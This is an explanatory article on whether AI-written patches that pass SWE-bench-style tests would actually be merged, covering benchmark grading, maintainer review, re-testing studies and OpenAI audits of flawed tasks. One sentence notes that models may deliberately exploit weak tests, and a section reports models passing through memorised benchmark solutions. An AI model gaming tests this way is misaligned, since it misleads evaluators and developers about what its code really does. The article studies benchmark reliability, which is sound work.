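# Does passing tests show that AI-written code could be merged?

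## How a test-based benchmark scores a patch, and what a merge requires

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. In the best-known benchmarks, each task is to repair or extend existing software. A program then grades the model's answer by running tests, which are short pieces of code that call the software with known inputs and check the output. A model's score is the share of tasks where its answer passes the tests.

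Software projects also run tests on new code, but a maintainer, a person with authority over changes, then reads the proposed change and decides whether to merge it, which means making it part of the project's main code. A score of 60% means that a model could handle 60% of user-reported problems only if passing the tests is nearly equivalent to satisfying the maintainer. There is reason to doubt that it is. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed.

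### From a fixed bug to a benchmark task

Much of the evidence comes from one benchmark, SWE-bench, and from later ones built the same way. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took its tasks from the public history of twelve popular Python projects, including the web framework Django, the machine-learning library scikit-learn and the documentation generator Sphinx. These projects keep their code on GitHub, where users file issues, which are written bug reports or feature requests. Anyone can respond to an issue with a pull request (PR), which submits a patch (a set of changes to the code) for the project to review and possibly include.

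The researchers collected about 93,000 pull requests and kept the 11,407 that the project had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. From each one, edits to files with a word such as "test" in their path went into the grader, and the remaining edits became the golden patch, the human-written fix that the project merged.

Then they ran the test files without the golden patch and again with it. A test that fails without the fix and passes with it is a fail-to-pass test, which shows whether a patch fixes the reported problem. A test that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test, which checks that a patch hasn't broken what already worked. The researchers dropped any candidate that would not install or had no fail-to-pass test. They also tried to drop those whose tests called functions that only the golden patch introduced, since nobody could be expected to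 guess the names. The finished benchmark has 2,294 tasks.

The model gets the text of the issue and the repository (the project's whole folder of code) as it stood just before the fix. It does not get the tests, the golden patch or the developers' discussion under the pull request. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the repository has 438,000 lines of code, and the golden patch edits about 33 lines, so finding where to make the change is a good part of the work. The model usually works through a scaffold, software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code as an agent, and then submits a patch.

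A program restores the repository to its old state, adds the hidden tests, applies the model's patch and runs the test files that the original pull request added or changed. The patch succeeds only if it applies and every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes; otherwise it scores zero. Most tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, but they have a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests, which check that earlier functions still work. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* calls a success "resolved", which means only that the required tests passed, not that the project closed the issue.

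The test that decides whether a patch fixes a bug can be a single line. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a good task from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. A user had reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1) because it used a variable before giving it a value. The original pull request added a line to the tests that calls kernS on that expression and checks that it returns the right fraction. This is a good check for the reported bug, but it would still pass if the patch also renamed half the variables in the file.

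### SWE-bench Verified

Some of the original tasks were nearly impossible. In one from scikit-learn, the issue describes a function that ignores its "copy" argument. The hidden test passes only if the code gives a deprecation warning (a notice that the argument will be removed) in the exact wording that developers agreed on in the pull request discussion. A model cannot read that discussion, so a sensible fix fails.

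OpenAI therefore worked with 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers judged each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators selected 500 of the remaining tasks and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that laboratories adopted the benchmark because it offered a strong signal of progress on real code, and that its scores became standard in announcements of new models. In the same article, OpenAI gave up the benchmark because of faulty tests and leaked solutions. In *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), Martinez and Franch counted 133 entries on its public leaderboard as of September 2025, 74 of them from industry.

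The screeners graded whether the issue was clear enough and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They could note in a free comment field that a test was too easy to satisfy, but they did not grade this. The screening therefore protected mainly against false negatives (correct patches that the grader rejects) and much less against false positives (wrong patches that the grader accepts). The screeners did not assess whether a maintainer would want the patch.

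The 500 tasks are also mostly small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that nearly half come from Django, that 87% are bug fixes, and that the screeners expected an experienced engineer to need less than an hour for about 90% of them. Tests ought to be a better substitute for review on small tasks, because a reviewer has less to object to in a five-line fix than in a new feature.

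### How a project takes in a change

A pull request to one of these projects first goes through continuous integration (CI), the automatic builds, tests and style checks that the project runs on each proposed change. If something fails, the contributor normally fixes it before anyone reviews the code. Up to this point, the process is much like the benchmark.

Then a person reads the patch. The Academy Software Foundation's *Code Review Best Practices* recommends that at least one reviewer other than the author criticise every pull request and approve it, possibly after changes. Scikit-learn generally requires two core developers to agree before a merge, according to its *Developers' Tips and Tricks*. Companies with private code do something similar. At Google, another engineer must confirm that the code is comprehensible and does what its author claims, and an owner of that part of the codebase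 must agree that the change is appropriate there.

The reviewer may approve the patch at once or request changes, in which case the contributor revises it, CI runs again and the reviewer takes another look. This may repeat several times before a maintainer merges the patch, so a request for changes is a normal part of the process. Benchmarks have no such stage, because the model submits one patch and gets no feedback. From here on, "mergeable" means that a maintainer would accept the patch as it stands. This is stricter than requiring that the patch could eventually be merged, since a patch that would be accepted after one review comment was addressed fails, as does a patch based on a misunderstanding of the problem.

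Reviewers check things the hidden tests do not, including whether a patch stays in scope. The maintainers of scikit-learn tell contributors not to modify unrelated lines, so that a pull request stays within what its description or issue covers. Even harmless extra edits create work for the project, because someone has to read them now and work around them later. The benchmark does not penalize these edits unless they break a test.

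Tests also don't measure readability. Under MIT Open Learning's *Code Review* handbook, reviewers check whether the code is needlessly complex, whether the names could be better and whether it duplicates something that already exists. At scikit-learn, comments should explain why the code does something, not restate the obvious. Code should also follow the project's conventions, such as how its files import one another or which helper functions everyone is supposed to use. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues read eleven patches from early models and found that the models wrote primitive Python, made little use of the rest of the codebase, and solved the exact problem with little regard for the project's style. Golden patches often also improved the surrounding structure to prevent later problems.

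Scikit-learn's reviewers also ask contributors to document the change in the changelog, the list of what is new in each version. They also want a non-regression test, one that fails on the current main code and passes with the patch, so that the bug can't return unnoticed. In a real project the contributor writes that test, but SWE-bench uses the one the human contributor wrote years ago and ignores any tests the model adds.

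Written rules don't cover everything a merge requires. Scikit-learn's contributing guide advises newcomers to review other people's pull requests to learn what quality the project expects, which suggests that its maintainers don't think written rules would be enough. Google's guidance for reviewers starts with whether the change is well designed and suits the system, which two competent people can disagree about.

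### From pass rate to merge rate

The two standards can come apart in both directions. A patch may pass the tests and be unfit to merge, and a patch may fail them and be fine, like a repair of the "copy" argument whose warning is worded differently. The share of tasks on which a model produces a mergeable patch is therefore a sum:

merge rate = P(pass) × P(mergeable if passed) + P(fail) × P(mergeable if failed)

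P(pass) is the ordinary benchmark score, and P(fail) is one minus that score. The other two quantities are the chances that a maintainer would accept a patch that has passed, or one that has failed. Estimating them requires someone to review patches, because a benchmark run only records whether each patch passes. The contribution of failed patches is probably small on SWE-bench Verified. METR set it to zero in its main analysis, after maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of those issues.

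Take two models and 100 tasks. The numbers are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that pass the tests | 70 | 60 |
| Mergeable among those that pass | 40 | 45 |
| Patches that fail the tests | 30 | 40 |
| Mergeable among those that fail | 2 | 1 |
| Mergeable patches in all | 42 | 46 |

The formula gives a merge rate of 0.70 × 40/70 + 0.30 × 2/30 = 0.42 for model A and 0.60 × 45/60 + 0.40 × 1/40 = 0.46 for model B. B's merge rate is higher even though A passes the tests more often (70% against 60%).

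People use a score like A's 70 in three ways, and the example shows problems with all of them. One is to read the score as how much of the work the model can do. As a measure of mergeable work, A's 70 is 28 points too high and B's 60 is 14 points too high. No fixed discount would correct both scores. Multiplying by 0.6 turns A's 70 into the correct 42, but it turns B's 60 into 36, which is ten points too low.

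Others only want a ranking, to choose between models, and for that the level need not be right. Write p for the pass rate, q for the chance that a passing patch is mergeable and r for the chance that a failing one is. The formula then rearranges to

merge rate = r + p × (q − r)

which goes up with p whenever q is greater than r. If q and r are the same for both models, the one that passes more tests also gets more merges, however badly the score overstates the level. The order can flip only when the models differ in q or r. In the example q is 57% for A and 75% for B; B would have drawn level with A at 41 mergeable patches among its 60 passing ones, or about 68%. A difference of that kind is easy to imagine between a model that writes tidy code and one that doesn't.

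Rankings have another weakness, unrelated to merging. Each score measures a model together with its scaffold. Brand and Denain cite a custom scaffold that alone raised the score of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, from 62.3% to 70.2%, a gain equal to most of A's lead over B in the invented example.

Forecasters care about the trend, meaning how fast models improve. Suppose A were B's successor from the same laboratory. The test score would rise ten points while the number of mergeable patches fell by four. Less dramatic cases are probably more common, and in those, whether tests track progress can depend on whether progress is measured in points or as a ratio. Suppose a laboratory's models rise from 40% to 80% on the tests (invented figures again), and ignore the failed patches. If maintainers would accept 60% of passing patches throughout, the merge rate rises from 24% to 48%. It doubles,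 as the test score does, but gains only 24 points against the score's 40. If the merge rate instead always lies 20 points below the score, it rises from 20% to 60%, which is the same gain in points as the score's but a tripling.

Near the top of the scale, the score also has little room to rise. A model that passes 95 of 100 tasks can double its merge rate while its score stays at 95, if its passing patches become twice as likely to satisfy a reviewer. METR estimates separately whether the score gives the wrong level and whether it gives the wrong trend, and is much more confident in its result on the level.

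### Why benchmarks use tests all the same

Tests can score many patches without using reviewers' scarce time. Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, ran all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in 62 to 73 minutes per model on one machine with 32 processor cores, including the time the models took to write their patches. A laboratory can repeat this for every new version of a model, but it could hardly ask Django's maintainers to read a few hundred patches each time. Scikit-learn's maintainers already ask contributors for patience because reviewing depends on busy volunteers.

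Tests are also repeatable. The grader runs each patch inside a container, a sealed environment with the right versions of all the other software the project needs. But containers built from the same recipe at different times may differ, because the recipe downloads packages from the internet. For that reason, and for speed, Epoch AI published a set of ready-made containers. Two laboratories that test the same patch in the same container should nearly always get the same verdict.

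Reviewers might disagree about the same patch, so a leaderboard based on their judgements could change with the choice of reviewers. When METR included 47 golden patches in its review, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, although their own projects had merged every one. Some of the shortfall may come from the setting, since the issues were old and the reviewers had no CI. But the same reviewers rated most of the golden patches as at least 80% of the way to a merge, and METR attributes part of the shortfall to taste in the final details.

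Tests still reflect some taste, however. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, not to set a standard for every possible solution. The article reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with the same kind of grading, which OpenAI used to recommend but no longer does. In the original SWE-bench, every model had to match the wording of scikit-learn's deprecation warning, which came out of a conversation between a few developers. Because this condition was the same for every model, the scores stayed comparable.

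## Wrong patches that pass the SWE-bench tests

Some patches pass the SWE-bench tests even though they leave the bug in place, or fix it and break something else. These patches are no use to a project, however tidy the code is, and only they count as false positives here. Working patches that a maintainer would dislike are not included.

### The seaborn example

Seaborn is a Python library for drawing charts. Its PolyFit function fits a curve to a set of points, each with an x and a y value. One SWE-bench task is to make the function handle missing data. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *UTBoost* that the task's test covers only the case where x and y both have missing values.

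An agent from IBM passed that test with a wrong patch. The patch removes missing x values and missing y values separately, then stops with an error if the numbers of x and y values left differ. Suppose a user has four points. If one point is missing both values, three x values and three y values remain, and the curve comes out right. If it is missing only its x value, three x values and four y values remain, and the user gets an error message instead of a curve. A correct function would drop the whole point. When the UTBoost researchers added a test with values missing from x alone, the golden patch passed and IBM's failed.

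The patch could also produce a wrong result without raising an error. Suppose the second point is missing its x value and the third is missing its y value. Three x values and three y values remain, so the patch raises no error, but the third point's x value, 3, now lines up with the second point's y value, 4. The function would probably fit its curve to (3, 4), which was never in the data.

The original test was reasonable for a fix that drops whole points, because it then hardly matters which of the two values is missing. The test becomes weak only when a benchmark uses it to judge fixes that work in other ways. IBM's agent never saw the test, so it can't have targeted this weakness. Models that deliberately exploit weak tests are a separate problem.

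### Early checks by hand

Researchers in automated program repair knew that wrong patches could pass tests long before language models could write patches. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, mention an older check of 84 passing patches for Java bugs, of which only 11 were correct. Repair tools at the time could run the tests while searching for a patch, so they often found one that did little more than pass the tests. SWE-bench hides its tests, which should help. According to Martinez and Franch, leaderboard entries from software engineering researchers typically separate correct patches from ones that merely pass, while papers aimed at the AI community report only the test results.

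Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) made the first careful count of wrong patches that pass the SWE-bench tests, in *SWE-Bench+*. Three of the researchers compared 251 passing patches by SWE-agent, an early scaffold, running OpenAI's GPT-4, with the golden patches. They judged 32 patches (12.75%) wrong and 37 incomplete, and another 9 changed different files or functions from the golden patch.

People more often cite another of their results, that the system's true score was 3.97%, not 12.47%. Weak tests explain less than half of that drop. The number of patches counted as correct fell from 286 to 91. Of the 195 excluded, 35 had no log confirming that every test had passed, and 82 were for issues whose text or comments already contained the solution. Copying a solution from the issue is little evidence of a model's skill, but the patch may well be correct, and a maintainer could merge it.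 The other 78 passed because of weak tests, and they account for 3.4 points of the 8.5-point drop.

Some of the 78 may have been fine too, since it is easy to make mistakes when comparing code by eye. Aleithan and colleagues give the example of a patch meant to let users go through a Django set in reverse order. They count it as wrong because it reverses only the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the golden patch reverses the whole dictionary. But going through a Python dictionary in reverse yields just its keys, so the two patches, as described, should give the same result. The figures are also for a system that solved one task in eight, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

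### Re-testing three systems

Wang and colleagues looked for a test that the golden patch passes and the model's patch fails, which is stronger evidence than a reader's impression. They used the 877 passing patches that three AI systems, CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands, produced on SWE-bench Verified.

Wang and colleagues began with tests that already existed. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break something tested in another file and still count as a success. They ran every test file in the repository on both the model's patch and the golden patch, and marked the model's patch as wrong if it failed a test that the golden patch passed. They repeated the deciding tests 20 times on the golden patch to exclude any that fail at random, and ignored formatting tests, such as checks for stray spaces.

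On this basis, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) were wrong, which lowered the three systems' scores by 4.5 points on average. One of the wrong patches, written by CodeStory for Django, stored session data in an old format that Django's existing function for reading that format apparently couldn't decode. Errors of this kind are the easiest to catch, because the projects had already written the tests, and running the full test suite in CI would have exposed the failure before anyone reviewed the code.

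Next they looked for errors that no developer had written a test for. Their tool, PatchDiff, finds functions that a patch affects, gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches and the surrounding code, and asks it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff keeps the test only if it passes 20 times out of 20 with one patch and fails at least once with the other. It found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%.

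That percentage is the share of passing patches that behave differently from the golden patch in at least one situation. To find out how many of those were wrong, Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 77 by hand against the issue, the code and the test results. They found 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

Half of the 22 wrong patches did what the issue asked but broke something else. In one SymPy task, a user who had turned off automatic evaluation tried to create the point (1, 2) and got the error "imaginary coordinates are not permitted". The golden patch corrects the faulty check for imaginary numbers. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, which fixes the user's problem but also allows points with coordinates that really are imaginary. Six other patches fixed the problem for only some inputs, three made harmful changes unrelated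 to the issue, and two contained basic mistakes, such as using an undefined name.

Most of the undecided patches address issues where the correct behavior isn't specified. For example, a Matplotlib user reported a crash when saving a figure object to a file, but nobody said whether a reloaded figure should still have its canvas (the object it is drawn on). The canvas is available after the golden patch but not after CodeStory's.

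### How much the scores were inflated

If the sample is representative, about 74 of the 260 differing patches (28.6%) are wrong. Another 23 patches failed the developers' own tests, although PatchDiff detected no difference. That makes about 97 wrong patches, or 11.0% of all the patches that passed the SWE-bench tests. Wang and colleagues estimate that wrong patches inflate SWE-bench scores by 6.4 percentage points on average (6.2 in their abstract).

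This estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the estimated inflation would be about 18 points. The sample is also small, and with the margin of error that Wang and colleagues state, the 6.4 points could be anything from about 5 to 8.

Later papers have mixed up the two percentages. Hassan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Software Engineering*, write that 29.6% of passing fixes "introduced behavioral regressions or were incorrect", which is nearly three times the estimate in the study they cite. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) more carefully states that many patches judged correct "behave differently from the reference fix". Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) also insist on distinguishing different behavior from incorrect behavior in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of research on the topic, because two correct patches may handle an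 unspecified input differently.

The distinction matters for comparing systems as well.

| System | Published score | After running all developer tests | After also removing every patch PatchDiff flagged, right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% | at most 44.0% |
| Learn-by-interact | 60.2% | 55.6% | at most 40.8% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% | at most 38.6% |

The order is the same in the first two columns, and Learn-by-interact's lead over OpenHands shrinks only from 7.2 points to 6.4. Removing only the flagged patches, and not the other developer-test failures, cuts that lead to 2.2 points. But most of the flagged patches might be fine, so this is weak evidence that the published gap was misleading.

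### Extra tests from a language model

Wang and colleagues' method needs a new search for every patch. The UTBoost researchers wanted tests that could stay in the benchmark and catch wrong patches in later submissions.

They had GPT-4o write the tests in stages. They gave it the issue, the original tests and a list of the project's files, and it picked three files where new tests might belong. It then used an outline of those files to choose the relevant functions, then the exact lines, and finally wrote the tests and any imports they needed. The researchers sampled 61 answers per task, at an average cost of $1.60. They ran the new tests on the golden patch and on the patches that had passed the original tests. Whenever the results differed, two researchers read the code to decide whether the original tests had missed a real error.

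One study found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 patches from leaderboard entries that had passed the tests for these tasks, 92 were wrong.

The researchers also found a fault in the grader itself. A test run prints a log, and a program called a parser reads the log to determine which tests passed. SWE-bench's parser misread entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task, it treated the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Errors of this sort affected the lists of required tests in 271 tasks, more than half of the benchmark, but the corrected parser exposed only 79 wrong patches. Together, the new tests and the corrected parser exposed 169 different wrong patches, including two that both methods caught.

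The leaderboard had 45 entries with published patches, so each lost fewer than four patches on average, or about 0.75 points. Eleven entries changed rank. Amazon's Q Developer Agent had led an agent called devlo by 55.0% to 54.2%, and the two now tied at 53.6%. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as showing that 24% of the top leaderboard positions are incorrect. The ranks did change, but only between entries that had been less than one point apart, and differences that small already meant little.

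UTBoost's total is best read as a minimum, because the researchers did not run the developers' other test files, which alone had caught 7.8% of the patches in Wang and colleagues' study. They could also check only those tasks that at least one agent had already solved.

### A re-test of newer agents

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), from UTBoost's lead author, Boxi Yu, uses a stronger model and a more aggressive method than UTBoost did. GPT-5 first writes tests from the issue, the golden patch and the existing tests. A program then works out which lines of code the golden patch affects, and GPT-5 adds tests for any that the first batch missed. In a second round, GPT-5 makes subtly faulty versions of the golden patch that still pass the original tests, and writes new tests to catch those that also pass the first-round tests. For the seaborn task, such a version might handle missing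 values only when they come in pairs.

The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, and scores fell by 14.6 points on average. TRAE with a ByteDance model dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. UTBoost's tests, run on the same patches, lowered scores by 0.7 points, so a small drop after re-testing may only mean that the new tests were also weak.

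The SWE-ABS researchers call all the rejected patches incorrect, which is probably too strong. They inspected the new tests by hand and found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, some tests required a peculiarity of the golden patch. They corrected those tests before calculating the figures above, and leaving out the new tests for all 53 tasks still gives a drop of 11.2 points. They also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error, and found faulty logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35. But they had no category for patches that can't be judged right or wrong from the issue, which were by far the largest group in Wang and colleagues' sample.

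Their main example, a Django issue, shows the difficulty. The issue is about changing how Django passes a database password to another program, through a setting that has to be text. The golden patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agents' patches don't, so they fail when the password is a number. One maintainer might call that a bug, and another might reply that passwords are text anyway.

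The two studies suggest that between a tenth and a fifth of passing patches were wrong. In the merge-rate formula, this means that q, the chance that a passing patch is mergeable, is at most about 0.8 to 0.9, even if reviewers have no complaints about style or scope.

The effect on rankings was larger than in UTBoost. All 30 agents changed places, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, where 1 would mean no change. This was partly because the top five agents had been within 2.4 points of one another, and their scores fell by 12.0 to 16.6 points. A reader could still tell a strong agent from a weak one, but not which of the top five was best.

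It is harder to say whether wrong patches distort the trend. The estimated share of wrong patches was about 31% for GPT-4 (the 78 of 251 that passed because of weak tests), 11.0% for the three systems in the 2025 study and 19.8% for the agents in SWE-ABS. But each team searched for wrong patches differently, and GPT-4's patches were for the full SWE-bench, not the Verified subset, so these figures don't show whether newer agents make fewer mistakes. In the closest to a like-for-like comparison, UTBoost's tests rejected about 1.2% of passing patches on the older leaderboard and 1.0% on the newer one. This suggests little change, though each figure is based on only a handful of tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends fixing this by running the stronger tests on stored patches from every system, including old submissions.

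Wrong patches also pass the tests for harder tasks. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the SWE-ABS tests lowered scores by 16.5 points on average. The sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, which makes the drop larger than it would be on the full benchmark, but SWE-Bench Pro's own tests were clearly no stronger than those of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI has also criticised SWE-Bench Pro's tests for rejecting correct code. The agents in both re-tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

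### How far stronger tests can go

Running all of a project's existing tests is an easy improvement, and it would have caught roughly two-thirds of the wrong patches in Wang and colleagues' estimate. Generated tests can catch more, but they usually take the golden patch as the standard of correct behaviour, so they treat even its incidental behaviour as required. The harder a model searches for differences, the more harmless ones it will find, and someone then has to decide which ones matter, which is slow. For example, a generated test could show Wang and colleagues that the two Matplotlib patches differed, but testing could not establish which behaviour the users wanted.

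Testing also has a logical limit, because a test can show that a patch is wrong but never that it is right. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) works out what this means for comparing repair tools. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 50 patches from each of two tools, and each tool has a few more patches that pass but that nobody has reviewed. New tests can only eliminate unreviewed patches. If they eliminate all of them, the tools tie at 50, and any that survive might still be wrong, so testing alone can never show which tool is better. Nafis's study of Java bugs used 34.7 hours of computing on three rounds of testing that, for this reason, could not have settled the comparison.

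Even if the tests caught every wrong patch, most of the rejections would remain. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the passing patches, some of them because core functionality failed. If at most a fifth of passing patches are wrong, then at least three in ten work but would still be rejected. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different patches and agents, but the error would have to be very large for wrong code to be the main reason for rejection.

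## OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Re-testing patches that have passed can only lower a model's score, because it can't find correct patches that the tests wrongly rejected. Those rejections make the model look weaker than it is. OpenAI looked for them in two audits in 2026, first of SWE-bench Verified and then of its intended successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The first audit also showed that models remembered some of the solutions, which raises their scores.

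### The February audit

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tasks. It audited the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported.

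OpenAI found that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for a very capable model or person. The tests were too narrow in 49 of these tasks and too wide in 26, and the other seven had various other flaws.

A narrow test requires an implementation detail that the issue leaves open. For example, Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user asked for these diagrams to show the types declared in the code. The golden patch happened to add a helper function called get_annotation, and the test file imports that function by name. An agent could produce the diagrams the user wanted and still fail, because without a function of that name the test file crashes before it checks anything.

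A wide test checks behavior that the issue doesn't mention. SymPy's nthroot_mod function solves equations in modular arithmetic, and a user reported that it sometimes missed the solution zero. The original pull request fixed this bug and two others. The benchmark gives the model only the report of the first bug, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the reported bug but failed the tests for the other two.

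A maintainer might well have merged either patch. The name of pylint's helper function hardly matters, and SymPy's maintainers could have merged the fix for one bug and left the other two issues open.

### How much of the benchmark is flawed

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited, which were tasks that o3 often failed. Tests that reject correct code make models fail, so flawed tests are likely to be more common in this sample than in the full benchmark. If the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit are all sound, 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed, or 16.4%. The real share could be somewhat higher, since o3 may have passed some over-strict tests by making the same choices as the original developer.

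Even 16.4% is well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain of Epoch AI estimated in 2025. They checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five top leaderboard entries had solved, and judged 14 invalid. If that rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is flawed. If it also holds for tasks that only one or two of the five entries solved, the figure is 10%.

Brand and Denain meant to be strict, and counted one task as invalid because the issue mentions negative hours but the tests also try negative minutes. They also reviewed tasks that five systems had failed and found flaws in 35%, compared with 59.4% in OpenAI's sample, although flaws should be at least as common in the tasks they reviewed. Perhaps OpenAI's six reviewers per task noticed more flaws or objected more readily. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives the 5 to 10% estimate.

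Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, avoided the sampling problem by rating all 500 tasks. They gave each task's issue and tests to two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models answered no for 117 tasks. One of these tasks involves a Django date field that crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The test requires the field to return "0-0-0", which isn't in the issue. On tasks whose quality was already known, the two models together flagged 89% of the over-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Those were clear cases, so the error rate on borderline tasks is unknown.

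| Source | Tasks examined | Judged flawed | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 of the 85 that five top entries all failed | 14 | 5–10%, by extrapolation |
| OpenAI | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 | at least 16.4% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | all 500, for over-strict tests only | 117 | 23% |

Aggarwal and Hu also estimated how over-strict tests affect scores. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen those tests, then re-ran 2,186 failed patches from the 30 best leaderboard entries, and 61% passed. Some of these patches must still be wrong, because looser tests also let more bad patches through. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests passed.

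If every patch that newly passed were correct, each of the 30 entries would gain 33 to 60 tasks, with a median of 45 (9 points), and 28 would change rank. These gains are upper limits. The SWE-ABS re-test of top entries on the same benchmark lowered scores by 14.6 points on average, so the two kinds of error, rejecting correct patches and accepting wrong ones, partly cancel out in the overall score. They don't cancel out on individual tasks, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out equally for every model.

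Over-strict tests also fail some patches that maintainers would merge. Such patches appeared rare in METR's check, but it covered only 27 issues, so the true rate could be several times higher. Suppose maintainers accepted half of the patches that newly passed once the tests were corrected, about the same share as for patches that passed the original tests. The merge rate would then rise by at most four or five points, too little to close the gap between test scores and merge rates.

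### Solutions the models remembered

Models learn from public text and code, including the projects in SWE-bench and their later fixes. The presence of benchmark tasks or solutions in this training data is called contamination.

OpenAI first noticed the contamination when its own model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, Django's tests require a new parameter named edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added edit_only "around 4.1 or 4.2", and it then included the parameter in its patch. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified, which is about as much as the best score had risen in six months.

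OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the golden patch and 15 turns with each model to draw out details. A judge model rated how much new information each response contained. When a model appeared to recall a task well, a second judge checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed the answer.

All three models could reproduce material from some tasks from memory. GPT-5.2 was given part of a sentence from a Django issue about skipping a database query when there is no username. It produced the exact fix, including a check for a missing password that wasn't in the hint. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the fix, down to the line numbers.

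The Claude example is weaker. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed by a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment from the function word for word. But the fix only deleted that comment and the code under it, so the quoted text was already in Astropy before the fix. Claude had clearly memorized Astropy's code, but it may not have seen the fix.

OpenAI published these examples without saying how many tasks each model could recall, or how far scores would fall if those tasks were removed. It reported that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training, because they knew details that the tests required but the issue left out. Over-strict tests are therefore worse than a penalty that affects all models equally. A model that remembers the original fix passes tests that a model reasoning well from the issue would fail, so a higher score on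 these tasks may reflect better memory.

A patch the model memorized may be mergeable, since it is the one the project merged. But passing the tests with it doesn't show much about how well the model will do on a new issue that has no fix yet.

### SWE-Bench Pro

In the same article, OpenAI advised other developers to report scores on SWE-Bench Pro. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page describes a benchmark of 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 projects. The tasks are larger than SWE-bench's, with reference patches that average 107 lines across four files. People also rewrote each problem description and added a list of requirements to make the tasks less ambiguous.

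To limit contamination, Scale took the public tasks from projects with copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Scale hoped this would keep AI companies from training on the code. When OpenAI questioned models about the tasks, it found fewer and milder cases of recall than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model recited a complete golden patch.

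One critic objected the next day in a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which describes an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help. Many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. One task is to let users of a forum program register without an email address, but the tests always supply one.

Another task requires a wrong answer. Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, had a bug that made its "is not one of" rule behave exactly like "is one of". The project later fixed this, but the benchmark had copied the old tests. They require the code to answer "false" when checking whether 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4.

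### The July audit

Five months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI published its own audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways.

In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the project's code, which helped them tell whether a developer could resolve an apparent gap in the instructions by exploring the project. A researcher read their findings and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

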